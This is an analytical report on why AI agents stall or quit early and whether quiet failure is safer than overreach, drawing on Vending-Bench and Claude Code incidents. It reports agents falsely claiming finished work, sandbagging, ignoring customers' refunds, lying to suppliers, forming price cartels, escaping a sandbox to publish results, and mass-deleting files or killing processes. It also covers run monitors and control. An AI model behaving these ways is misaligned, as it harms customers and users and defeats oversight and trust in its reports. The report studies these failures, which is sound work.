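A model may also stop early because it expects to run out of context. The best evidence is Anthropic's report that Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrapped up tasks too soon as it approached its limit. *LOCA-bench* (2026) describes models becoming "impatient" as their context grows. One agent had to search a shop's catalogue of more than 200 products. It looked at 100, found none that qualified, and concluded it had seen the whole catalogue.

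That agent misjudged how much it had read, which is different from believing it was short of space. In *Issue*, a Hacker News thread about Claude Code, one user complains that the agent had begun to write "I've been burning too many tokens". This anecdote is weak evidence because an agent's stated reason for stopping may not be the real one.

A reviewer can easily test the effect of the agent's belief about its remaining space separately from the effect of the actual length. The reviewer restarts the agent from the same history and changes only a line that states the remaining space, for example 20,000 tokens in half the restarts and 900,000 in the rest. If the agent submits unfinished work more often when it reads the lower number, the belief contributes to premature quitting.

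### What the environment rewards

An agent may idle because idling has no consequences. This could explain why, without the $2 daily fee in Vending-Bench, GPT-4o mini sold no more than it did with the fee and seemed to get stuck waiting for the next day. Backlund and Petersson suggest that the fee had put pressure on the agent to work.

This is plausible, but the result has another explanation. A stuck agent that pays a fee eventually goes bankrupt, which ends the run, but without the fee it can keep waiting until it reaches the message cap. Removing the fee would therefore increase the amount of waiting on record even if agents got stuck just as often. The runs with a $5 fee, which all ended before day 100, don't show which explanation is right, because raising the fee makes the money run out sooner as well as increasing the pressure to earn.

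*UltraHorizon* (Luo, Zhang et al., 2025) provides clearer evidence that agents respond to what the environment requires. In one of its three tests, the agent submits pairs of letter sequences, sees how five hidden rules transform them, and finally has to describe the rules. The five models averaged between 54 and 99 tool calls when they had to run 50 experiments before answering, but only between 18 and 25 when they could stop at any time.

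Qwen3-235B's score on this test also fell by 6.44 points. But doing less doesn't always lower the score. In a genetics test from the same benchmark, DeepSeek-V3 cut its tool calls from 71 to 12 when it could choose, and scored slightly higher.

A reviewer can test the role of incentives by changing the consequences of waiting while keeping the task the same. One version might require a minimum number of checks before the agent can submit, and another might add a daily estimate of missed sales to the morning report. Every version should run for the same number of simulated days, so that bankruptcy doesn't remove the idle agents from the comparison.

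### The agent's own history

At each step, a model reads what it did before and tends to continue in the same way. Luo and colleagues use the term in-context locking for agents that become fixed on their early patterns, assumptions or habits. Such an agent may keep trying variations of its first idea even when the results don't support it.

To measure this, Luo and colleagues calculated the entropy of the model's output, which is a measure of how uncertain it is about the next token:

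```
entropy = - sum of p x log2(p) over all possible next tokens
```

The entropy is 2 bits if four tokens each have a probability of 25%, and about 0.24 bits if one has 97% and the other three have 1% each. For GLM-4.5, the only model shown, the median entropy fell during a run in all three tests, then rose a little at the end, when the agent wrote its final answer.

Luo and colleagues say that the falling entropy confirms in-context locking, but entropy can also fall without locking. An agent that has worked out the rules should be more certain, and tool calls in a familiar format are easy to predict whatever the agent believes. To show locking, they would need to compare runs where the agent's early idea was right with runs where it was wrong, and find that entropy fell just as much in both.

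Clearing an agent's history can help show whether that history is making it stall. When the history approaches the context limit, one harness deletes everything except the standing instructions and prompts the agent to reread its notes. A reviewer can do the same at the point where an agent stalls, and compare the result with restarts that keep the full history. If the agent tries something new only after the reset, its history was probably causing the stall.

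The agent's notes can affect this comparison by carrying a mistake over to the new context, as o3's old to-do items did in the AI Village. But Gumaan's small models repeated a failed call more often after a clean restart than when they had a short description of the failure. So it makes sense to try two resets, one with the agent's own notes and one with a brief factual summary by the reviewer.

### Recovering from a wrong assumption

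Assuming that a delivery had arrived should have been a small mistake in Vending-Bench, because the agent only had to check again later. Several studies from 2026 show how often agents fail to recover from their mistakes:

- *When to Intervene?* (2026) examined 727 runs that contained errors. Agents completed 60.0% of tasks when they recovered from every error, 18.0% when they recovered from some and 20.6% when they recovered from none.
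- *AI Planning Framework for LLM-Based Web Agents* (2026) compared two web agents with a human's route through each task. The agents got back on track after about 36% and 31% of their deviations.
- *Latent Failure, Distant Repair* (2026) put six computer-use agents back into situations that their own earlier errors had created, without telling them that anything was wrong. Only Claude Opus 4.8 noticed the error more than a third of the time, and its best rate was 44%.

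Noticing the error made little difference in the last of these. Agents passed 15.6% of runs in which they recognised the error and 12.2% of those in which they didn't. They often identified the problem but left the damage in place or repaired only part of it. Partial recovery didn't help in *When to Intervene?* either.

These figures don't prove that the first error caused the final failure, because agents make more errors on hard tasks and also fail them more often. The same caution applies to an older result in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026). GPT-4's code edits eventually succeeded 90.5% of the time, but only 57.2% of the time after a failed edit. The edits that failed once were probably harder to begin with.

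*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* also has a simple model of why recovery matters so much. A run is clean, contaminated by an error, or failed. At each step, a contaminated run becomes clean again with probability r or fails with probability b. The chance that it recovers before it fails is therefore:

```
chance of recovery = r / (r + b)
```

If b is 5%, an agent with a 1% chance of repairing the error at each step recovers 17% of the time, and one with a 20% chance recovers 80% of the time. These numbers are illustrative, but they show why a harness that prompts an agent to check its assumptions could help even if the agent makes just as many mistakes.

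A reviewer can test whether a wrong assumption caused a stall by restarting the agent with the correct fact, such as "The delivery will arrive this afternoon." If the agent waits for the delivery and then restocks, the assumption probably caused the stall. If it doesn't, the assumption could still be the cause, because the agent may already have done something it can't undo. The reviewer should then restart the agent from a point before the mistake.

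### Training and product settings

Training can unintentionally teach a model to do less. Developers often train models by having them attempt tasks and rewarding good attempts, and they may deduct points for length because long answers are slow and expensive. Suppose a complete report earns 1 point, the agent loses 0.01 points for each file it reads, and the grader notices skipped files half the time and gives the report zero when it does. Reading another 69 files loses the agent 0.69 points, while skipping them loses it 0.5 points on average, so training would favour skipping them.

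Outsiders rarely have the data to test this on a commercial model. A dispute over Claude Code in spring 2026 provides better evidence about product settings, which can have a similar effect and are much easier to change.

Stella Laurenzo, an AI director at the chip company AMD, published an audit of her team's agent logs in April. According to InfoQ (2026), it covered 6,852 session files, 17,871 blocks of reasoning and 234,760 tool calls. Laurenzo argued that the agent had become less effective since around February. Her team used a stop hook, a script that runs when the agent tries to end its turn, to catch it giving up early, dodging responsibility or asking for unnecessary permission. TechRadar reports that such cases rose from zero in early March to about ten a day.

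The audit is large, but it covers only one team, whose tasks may have changed over the period. The count of zero would also mean little if the hook wasn't yet running. A comment in *Issue* quotes a statement in the report that Claude Opus 4.6 produced it from its own session logs, so someone should check the report's interpretations against the raw data.

Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traced users' complaints to three changes:

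| Change | In effect |
|---|---|
| Default reasoning effort lowered from high to medium | 4 March to 7 April |
| Bug that kept discarding the model's earlier reasoning | 26 March to 10 April |
| Instruction to write at most 25 words between tool calls and 100 in a final response, unless the task needs more | 16 to 20 April |

The first and third changes fit the idea that pressure to use less computation and write less makes an agent do less work. Anthropic lowered the effort setting because the model sometimes thought for so long that the program seemed frozen. Its tests had found only slightly lower intelligence at medium effort, but users noticed the difference. Anthropic added the word limit to make Opus 4.7 less verbose. Weeks of testing found no problem, but a broader set of tests later showed a 3% drop on one evaluation.

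The three changes don't fully explain Laurenzo's findings. The limit on words came too late to affect her audit, which people were already discussing by 6 April. The other two changes could account for some of the increase in March, but neither had happened in February, when she says the decline began, so a decline that early would need another cause.

Boris Cherny of Anthropic, posting on Hacker News as bcherny, found a possible cause of invented facts in five transcripts from another user. Claude Code lets the model decide how much to reason on each turn, and the model had not reasoned at all on the turns where it invented facts, even though every session used high effort. Cherny suggested a setting that forces a fixed reasoning budget. Five transcripts from one user can't show how common this problem was.

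A reviewer can test these settings by replaying the same saved steps at two effort levels, with and without a fixed reasoning budget, and with one line of the standing instructions removed at a time. Anthropic found the effect of the word limit by removing lines this way. The effect of training is harder to test, because running an older and a newer model in the same harness can show that behaviour changed, but not which part of the training changed it.

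### Faults in the harness

The second change in Anthropic's table was a fault in the harness that looked like a fault in the model. Claude Code was supposed to delete old reasoning once, when a user returned to a session after more than an hour, but a bug made it do so on every later turn as well. The agent kept working without the reasoning behind its earlier choices, and users described it as forgetful and repetitive.

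The fault affected only sessions that had been idle for more than an hour, and two unrelated experiments at Anthropic made it harder to reproduce. InfoQ reports that Anthropic's staff had been using different builds from the public one. A fresh session with the same model and task would have worked normally, and a reviewer might have concluded that the original failure was bad luck. A saved restart point therefore has to include the harness's settings and state as well as the conversation.

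A tool that never returns is another fault that can pass for idling. In these fictional records, both agents do nothing useful for an hour:

```
Agent A
10:02  call    search_orders("overdue")
11:02  (no further entries)

Agent B
10:02  call    search_orders("overdue")
10:02  result  14 overdue orders
10:03  call    wait(minutes=59)
11:02  result  59 minutes passed
```

Agent A is still waiting for its tool, so the model has had no chance to act. Agent B received the list of overdue orders and chose to wait. The difference is easy to miss if a summary reads only "no activity for an hour".

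Faults like Agent A's occur in real products. Anthropic's *Changelog* (2026) includes two such bugs, since fixed, in Claude Code. In one, signing in to an external tool server hung if another program was using the same network port. In the other, the permission dialog crashed when one agent in a team asked to use a tool. A user who saw that agent do nothing afterwards might have blamed the model.

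An agent can also get stuck on an approval request because its operator misunderstood how approval works. In Claude Code, an operator can write a hook that inspects each proposed tool call. If the hook finishes without any output, the call goes on to the normal permission check, and Anthropic's documentation warns that a hook doesn't approve a call by staying silent. An operator who assumes that it does could leave an agent running overnight and later find it waiting for someone to click "Allow".

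Even when every tool works, the way a harness reports errors can determine whether the agent recovers. *Same Error, Different Recovery* (2026) tested this with simulated errors. In one condition, the error appeared as an ordinary tool result. In the other, the harness removed the failed call and put a note about it in the user's turn. These are the shares of correct next actions, with no further guidance:

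| Model | Temporary error, as tool result | Temporary error, as note | Permanent error, as tool result | Permanent error, as note |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0% | 100% | 100% | 60% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 37% | 100% | 100% | 30% |
| Qwen3-32B | 32% | 92% | 100% | 100% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 98% | 100% | 2% | 0% |

The correct response was to retry after a temporary error and stop after a permanent one. With an ordinary tool result, Qwen3-8B never retried and would have looked like a model that gives up too easily. With the note, it always retried after temporary errors but failed to stop after 40% of permanent ones. Adding one sentence of guidance to the note fixed this for all the models tested except Llama, which almost never stopped. The note changed both where the message appeared and whether the failed call was present, so the table doesn't show which change mattered.

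To test for a harness fault, the reviewer can run the last tool call by hand, replace the tool with a dummy that immediately returns a fixed answer, or try an unrelated model. If both models stall at the same call, the tool or the harness is the likely cause, though an ambiguous task can also make several models fail, as Vending-Bench's delivery emails did.

### An order for the tests

The cheapest tests need no model calls at all, so it makes sense to start with these:

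1. Look at the last entry before the stall. If it is a tool call without a result, investigate the tool, the approval settings and the harness before the model.
2. Read the exact prompt at the failing step. Check whether the fact the agent needed was there, and whether the harness had removed any results or reasoning.
3. Compare the date of the first failure with the dates of changes to the model, the harness, the instructions and the effort setting.
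4. Sample the failing step about 20 times unchanged. Then do the same with each suspected cause altered in turn, for example by supplying the correct fact, replacing failed calls with a summary, or raising the effort.
5. Let the most promising restarts run for another 50 steps or so, since an agent can take one sensible action and then stall again.
6. Rerun the whole task under different conditions.

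The fourth step uses far fewer tokens than the sixth. With a 30,000-token prompt, 20 samples use about 600,000 input tokens, so sampling the unchanged prompt and four altered versions takes about three million. A single full run of Vending-Bench uses around 25 million, and 20 runs in each of two settings would use a billion. Full reruns are mainly worthwhile for testing memory size and daily fees, whose effects can take weeks of simulated time to appear.

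## Judging whether quiet failure is safer

Tracing a stall to its cause takes time, so someone who runs many agents has to decide which failures to deal with first. An agent that stops is a less urgent problem than one that threatens a supplier, as long as somebody notices the stop soon and nothing bad happens in the meantime. Otherwise, the stop can do more harm than the threat.

### Why stopping can be the safer failure

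An agent that makes no tool calls can't send a threat, delete a file or spend money. If the businesses in Vending-Bench had been real, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's operator would have had to explain why the agent had sent a report to the FBI, while o3-mini's operator could have restarted the stalled agent and carried on.

An inactive agent is easy to restart because it leaves most things as they were. Restarting doesn't help much after a destructive action. Nolan reports that an agent running GPT-5.6 Sol deleted almost all the files on investor Matt Shumer's Mac after he had given it fewer safety restrictions than normal. The agent worked for more than an hour before he stopped it, and restarting it would not have brought the files back.

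Giving up can also keep an agent within its limits. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes an internal model built to work alone for very long periods. Earlier models stopped and returned to the user when they met a restriction in their sandbox, the closed-off environment they worked in. The new model often kept trying and sometimes looked for ways to act outside the sandbox.

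In one internal test, OpenAI told a model to post its results only to a company channel, but the benchmark's instructions called for a public submission. The model followed the benchmark, and after about an hour it found a way past the restrictions and published the results. Earlier models gave up on that part of the task. A grader who counted completed steps would have marked them down for quitting, even though OpenAI didn't want a public submission.

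OpenAI says those models were less persistent and failed to find a way around the restriction. So they may not have stopped out of respect for it, and some of the safety came from a lack of ability. An operator can't count on that kind of safety to last as models improve.

### Why it may only be harder to see

In many jobs, doing nothing is itself harmful. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026) describes Vending-Bench Arena, where agents run competing vending machines at the same location. Across six games, Claude Opus 5 paid customers $8.54 in refunds, while GPT-5.6 Sol paid $655 and still won. In one game, Opus 5 reasoned that ignoring the refund emails would save money and tokens because there was no clear penalty. It wronged its customers without sending any alarming messages. The article reports Andon Labs' findings second-hand.

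A false claim of completion can do more damage than silence because people act on it and are discouraged from looking for the problem. After Claude Code reported that it had checked all 80 files, the user had no obvious reason to open the 69 it had skipped. If the agent had crashed, the user would have noticed the missing report.

People also tend to notice quiet failures late. Nolan points out that people working with a chatbot can correct errors as they appear, whereas agents now run for hours with nobody to notice a skipped step. Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist and Turing Award winner, told her that agents' tendency to cut corners also undermines evaluation and oversight. This is an expert's opinion, not a measurement, but it is plausible. For example, if a company uses one agent to review another's code, and the reviewer approves files it never opened, the company will still rely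 on that review.

A stall can also lead to more drastic action. In an incident that OpenAI judged low-severity, many of the long-horizon model's processes got stuck and every command hung. The model then issued a command to kill every process it had permission to kill, but the command timed out before it could run. An operator who had dismissed the stall as harmless would have missed the chance to intervene before the model issued that command.

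### Fail-stop, omission and gray failure

Engineers who build reliable computer systems have long studied which kinds of breakdown are easiest to recover from. Schlichting and Schneider (1983), in *Fail-Stop Processors*, described an ideal one. A fail-stop processor has three properties:

1. It halts before a fault can make it produce a wrong result.
2. Other processors can detect that it has halted.
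3. Its saved data stays intact, and other processors can read it.

Recovery is then simple, because another processor can detect the halt, read the data and take over. The argument that quiet failure is safer assumes a stalled agent has all three properties.

An agent that stops partway, honestly reports that it has stopped, and leaves good records for whoever takes over comes close to a fail-stop processor. An agent that falsely claims to have finished is nothing like one, because the claim is itself a wrong result and hides the halt.

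In an omission fault, a component fails to send some of the responses it should, though it may otherwise work normally. Opus 5's unanswered refund emails are an example. Omissions are hard to detect because a missing response looks the same as a late one. The usual remedy is a timeout, which treats a response as missing after a set period, but it works only if someone has recorded that a response was due.

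*Gray Failure* (Huang, Guo and colleagues, 2017) describes failures in large cloud systems that a system's monitor misses but its users notice. For example, a server may answer the monitor's test messages while the programs that depend on it get errors. The paper's main recommendation is to make monitors measure something closer to what users experience.

| Fault | What others can see | Example in an agent |
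|---|---|---|
| Fail-stop | The halt and the work saved so far | Enters 3 of 12 invoices and reports that it has stopped |
| Omission | Normal work, with some responses missing | Restocks the machine but ignores refund emails |
| Gray failure | Activity on the monitor, but no results for the user | Spends a week searching for a spreadsheet instead of playing games |

Many quiet failures are gray failures, in which a system looks healthy to its monitors but not to its users. Monitors often rely on a heartbeat, a regular signal that a component is still running. o3-mini would have passed a heartbeat check throughout its stall because it answered every prompt. A count of recent useful actions comes closer to what the user sees.

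Even immediate detection isn't enough if inaction is harmful. An agent that drafts reports can usually stop for an hour without hurting anyone, but if an agent monitors a vaccine freezer's temperature, someone has to take over as soon as it stops. The alarm must also reach a person who can act on it, or an honest report of failure is hardly more useful than silence. In the arena, agents could report problems to management, but according to TechRepublic every email received the same automatic reply and nobody intervened.

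### Comparing losses with assumed numbers

A simple formula shows how detection time affects the comparison:

```
loss = direct damage + hourly loss x hours undetected
```

Suppose a loud failure causes $500 of damage, someone finds it after one hour, and each hour without a working agent costs $50. The total loss is $550. A silent failure with no direct damage reaches the same total after 11 hours and costs more from then on:

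| When someone finds the silent failure | Hours undetected | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| After one working day | 8 | $400 |
| At break-even with the loud failure | 11 | $550 |
| The next morning | 16 | $800 |
| After a weekend | 64 | $3,200 |

The break-even point depends heavily on the hourly loss. At $500 an hour, a silent failure costs more than the same loud one after two hours. In Vending-Bench 2, Claude Opus 4.7 made an average profit of about $10,400 in a year, or $29 a day. An agent that normally earned that much could be idle for more than 17 days before the lost profit equaled $500 of damage.

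Operators can limit the loss by checking more often, but checks cost money too. If failures start at random times and every check catches a stalled agent, a stall lasts half the interval between checks on average. The cost of checks and stalls together is then:

```
cost per hour = check cost / interval
              + failures per hour x hourly loss x interval / 2

cheapest interval = sqrt(2 x check cost / (failures per hour x hourly loss))
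```

If a check costs $2, the agent stalls once every 400 hours, and each hour stalled loses $50, checking about every 5.7 hours costs the least. Checks and stalls together then cost about $0.71 per hour of operation, compared with $1.58 with daily checks.

The assumption of a constant hourly loss is often wrong. If a payroll agent stalls on Monday, the company may lose nothing until payday on Friday, when the loss is large. Direct damage can also be hard to price. A deleted database with no backup has no obvious dollar value, and an operator may prefer many idle hours to even a small chance of losing it. A quiet failure can also cause direct damage if someone makes an expensive decision based on a false report.

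### Passive and overreaching models in vending tests

If passivity and misconduct were opposite ends of one scale, developers could make agents better behaved only by making them less effective. Claude Opus 4.8 looks like an example of this trade-off. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (May 2026) reports none of the deception or power-seeking that the company had found in Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 and Mythos Preview, another Anthropic model. Opus 4.8 still joined price cartels, though less often. It also earned much less than earlier models and often left its vending machine mostly empty, while Opus 4.7 kept its own stocked.

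The empty machine may well have been a quiet failure, but Opus 4.8 also lost money through active mistakes that better conduct doesn't explain. It sent about thirty times as much money to fraudulent wholesalers as Opus 4.7, including more than $9,000 in one run for a "membership". It accepted supplier prices about twice as high, and it rewrote the same strategy document around 100 times per run. In the arena, it priced a Coke well above its competitors' and refused to lower the price even when sales stopped.

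Andon Labs suspects a memory problem. When it lowered the reasoning effort from "Max" to "High", Opus 4.8 did much better, though still worse than Opus 4.7. At Max, the model used about five times as many reasoning tokens, and the harness compacted its context more than twice as often. If information lost in compaction caused the poor results, much of the drop in earnings had nothing to do with ethics. Anthropic also found Opus 4.8 somewhat less robust than Opus 4.7 in several agentic contexts, including against prompt injection, in which text the agent reads contains instructions meant to hijack it. Falling for scams is a different weakness, but a model that is easier to manipulate might also fall for more of them.

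Claude Fable 5 misbehaved more and still did poorly. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (June 2026) reports that the model lied to a supplier about a competing quote and planned to make a rival depend on it for stock. Fable 5 earned less than Opus 4.7 at every level of reasoning effort. In the arena, it was the only model to propose price-fixing, and it finished behind Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5.

Results for other models don't line up neatly either. The balances below come from solo runs, while some of the conduct comes from the arena:

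| Model | Final balance | Conduct that Andon Labs reported |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | $15,500 | Never lied |
| GPT-6 Sol | $14,400 | Lied to suppliers and kept goods it had not paid for |
| Claude Opus 5 | $11,200 | Proposed or joined price cartels in all six arena games |
| Grok 4.7 | $10,500 | Lied to suppliers and rivals, and refused most refunds |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,200 | Rejected collusion but lied to suppliers and refused refunds |
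| GPT-5.5 | $7,500 | Quoted prices that matched reality |

The test gives agents little reason to behave well, because Andon Labs tells them it will judge them solely on their bank balance. GPT-6 Astra still earned the most, so an agent doesn't have to deceive anyone to do well.

Two comparisons within model families hint at a trade-off. GPT-6 Sol earned 50% more than GPT-5.6 Sol and was the first GPT model that Andon Labs had seen lie to suppliers. Opus 5.5 considered and rejected collusion about thirty times, and earned about $1,900 less than Opus 5. But that gap is smaller than the leaderboard's margin of about $2,100 either side of Opus 5's average, and successive models differ in many other ways.

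An inactive agent also has fewer chances to misbehave. Fable 5 sent about six times as many emails to other agents as Opus 4.8. In separate business simulations, Fable 5 formed price-fixing cartels in 9 of 12 runs, and Opus 4.8 did in 4 of 12. Two equally cartel-prone models would differ by at least that much about 10% of the time. The email data is more informative, because Fable 5 still sent coordination emails at more than twice Opus 4.8's rate after Andon Labs adjusted for volume.

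A reviewer should likewise divide the number of violations by the number of opportunities before concluding that a quiet agent is well behaved. Suppose one agent sends 100 emails and proposes a cartel in ten of them, while another sends ten emails and proposes a cartel in one. The second agent commits a tenth as many violations but has the same rate per email. If someone fixed its idling, it might commit as many as the first.

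An agent's reason for holding back matters too. Andon Labs thought that when Opus 4.8 declined to do something unethical, it usually did so because it feared the consequences. In one case, it rejected collusion as "risky and probably against the rules". An agent with that motive might behave worse where it expects no penalty.

### Whether training against quitting causes overreach

Developers can discourage quitting by rewarding persistence, but this may encourage agents to break rules to finish a task. Suppose a model earns 1 point for a completed task and nothing for stopping. If it can complete a task only by exceeding its permissions, training would favour the violation, because stopping honestly earns nothing and the violation earns a point whenever the grader misses it.

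Penalties can change this. If the grader catches half of the violations and gives them −1 point, the average reward for a violation falls to zero:

```
0.5 x 1 + 0.5 x (-1) = 0
```

Giving 0.3 points for an honest stop would then make stopping the best choice. But if the grader also gave 0.3 points for stopping on tasks the agent could finish, the agent would score higher on average by giving up whenever its chance of success was below 30%. Grading this way therefore requires knowing which tasks are possible within the rules, which is much easier with invented tasks than with real ones.

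Bengio describes this sort of laziness as a form of reward hacking, in which a model does what is easiest despite its instructions. On this view, a false completion claim and a broken rule can have the same cause, since both let the model earn credit without doing the work as intended. Training that punishes only one of them might push the model towards the other.

The public evidence on whether this happens is indirect. OpenAI's long-horizon model was more persistent than earlier models and overreached more, which fits the theory. But it was also more capable, so the comparison can't show whether persistence or capability led to the overreach.

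OpenAI's response suggests that developers can reduce overreach without making agents give up sooner. OpenAI paused access, built new tests from the incidents, and trained the model to remember instructions during long runs, which its models had been worse at. It reports that the model then stayed aligned for longer. If some overreach happens because an agent forgets a restriction, better memory could reduce it without making the agent less persistent.

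OpenAI also added a monitor that reviews the whole run and can pause it and alert the user, who can resume it after a false alarm. This makes overreach close to a fail-stop fault, because the agent halts and someone knows about it. When OpenAI replayed a small set of earlier cases, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be low-severity. The post gives no catch rate, so it is hard to tell how much the monitor would help elsewhere.

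OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, reports a test in which an agent faces a difficult or impossible task. Without production safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol went beyond its authorised target in 48% of cases and Astra in none. Astra also leads Vending-Bench 2, so it doesn't seem to have achieved this by becoming passive.

This is encouraging, but OpenAI designed the test for its own models, and other tests may find overreach that this one missed. The 0% also doesn't show what Astra did instead, because an agent would score 0% whether it reported that the task was impossible, kept trying within the rules, falsely claimed success or quit immediately.

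To test directly whether rewarding only completion causes overreach, researchers could train two copies of one model that differ only in whether they earn credit for honest stops. Both copies would attempt tasks that are possible within the rules, tasks that are possible only by breaking a rule, and impossible tasks. The researchers would count completions, honest stops, false claims and violations for each kind of task. If rewarding only completion does cause overreach, the copy that gets no credit for stopping should commit more violations. All four counts are necessary because a drop in violations could come with a rise in false claims.

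### What a stalled run says about ability

A stalled run shows that an agent failed, but it is poor evidence that the model couldn't do the task. If a model stalls in 25% of its runs and succeeds in 80% of the others, its overall score is 60%. A company that plans to give the agent one attempt at each job should use that figure.

A safety team testing for dangerous abilities should worry about the higher chance that at least one of several attempts succeeds, because a malicious user can try again. If attempts are independent, that chance is 94% for three attempts. The team could also underestimate the model by testing it at a single effort setting. If Andon Labs had run Opus 4.8 only at Max effort, the model would have looked much less capable than it is.

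Leaving out the stalled runs may instead make the 80% too high, because agents probably stall more on hard tasks, which leaves an easier set than average. It is better to restart the stalled runs, perhaps with a continuation prompt, and publish the scores with and without the restarts, alongside the share of runs that stalled.

A model could also stall on purpose. Researchers call deliberate underperformance sandbagging, and a model might do it to avoid restrictions that would follow a high score. The record could look identical to that of an accidental failure, with the same skipped tests and early stop. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) presents case studies of frontier models acting as agents, including cases of code sabotage and mislabelling. These cases show that harmful work by agents isn't purely hypothetical, but not how often a stall is deliberate.

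An evaluator can test whether an agent has a motive for stalling by changing only the stakes. In half of the runs, the evaluator would state in the instructions that a high score will lead to restrictions on the model, and in the other half that the score has no consequences. An agent that stalls because it has lost track of the task should stall about equally often in both. If it stalls in 14 of 20 runs with restrictions at stake and 5 of 20 without, the stakes probably affect its behaviour. Equal rates would be weaker evidence that they don't, since the model might recognise both versions as tests.

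Fable 5 reasoned that skipping a payment was acceptable because the customers were part of the simulation. An agent that neglects its duties for this reason is able to perform them and isn't necessarily trying to look weak. It may just not take the test seriously, in which case it could behave better or worse in a real business.

### Incoherent and systematic failure

The question of accident or intent also matters for judging how dangerous future agents will be. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, ask whether very capable models will fail by systematically pursuing the wrong goals or by taking nonsensical actions that serve no goal. They divide a model's errors into bias, which is consistent across repeated attempts, and variance, which changes from one attempt to the next. Their measure, error-incoherence, is the share of the error that comes from variance. With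 squared errors, it is:

```
error-incoherence = variance / (bias^2 + variance)
```

Hägele and colleagues found that failures became more incoherent the longer models spent reasoning and acting, for all the tasks and frontier models they measured. The effect of model size varied between experiments, so they conclude that scale alone seems unlikely to eliminate incoherence.

This is some evidence against reading a typical stall on a long task as part of a hidden plan. But the measure can be misleading for quiet failures, as three fictional agents with 12 invoices to enter show. The error here is the share of invoices missing, squared and averaged over many runs:

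| Agent | What happens | Average error | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Enters 3 invoices in every run | 0.56 | 0% |
| B | Enters all 12 in half of its runs and none in the rest | 0.50 | 50% |
| C | Enters all 12 in 90% of its runs and none in the rest | 0.10 | 90% |

Agent C is by far the most reliable and also the most incoherent, because most of its small remaining error comes from occasional failures. Incoherence can therefore rise even when an agent becomes much more reliable. Agent A is perfectly coherent, but this could be because it misread the instructions in the same way each time, not because it was pursuing a goal.

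The measure also compares whole runs, so it doesn't detect consistency within a single run. o3-mini repeated the same behaviour for hundreds of messages, but if its other runs ended differently, the stall would add to the variance. And a model that sandbagged in randomly chosen runs would look incoherent even though it was acting strategically.

The distinction still helps in choosing precautions. If agent C's failures are independent, running it twice reduces the chance that it enters no invoices from 10% to 1%. Its fault is easy to miss in testing, though, because an evaluator needs 29 runs for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. Agent A's fault shows up in the first run, but rerunning the agent would never get the other nine invoices entered.
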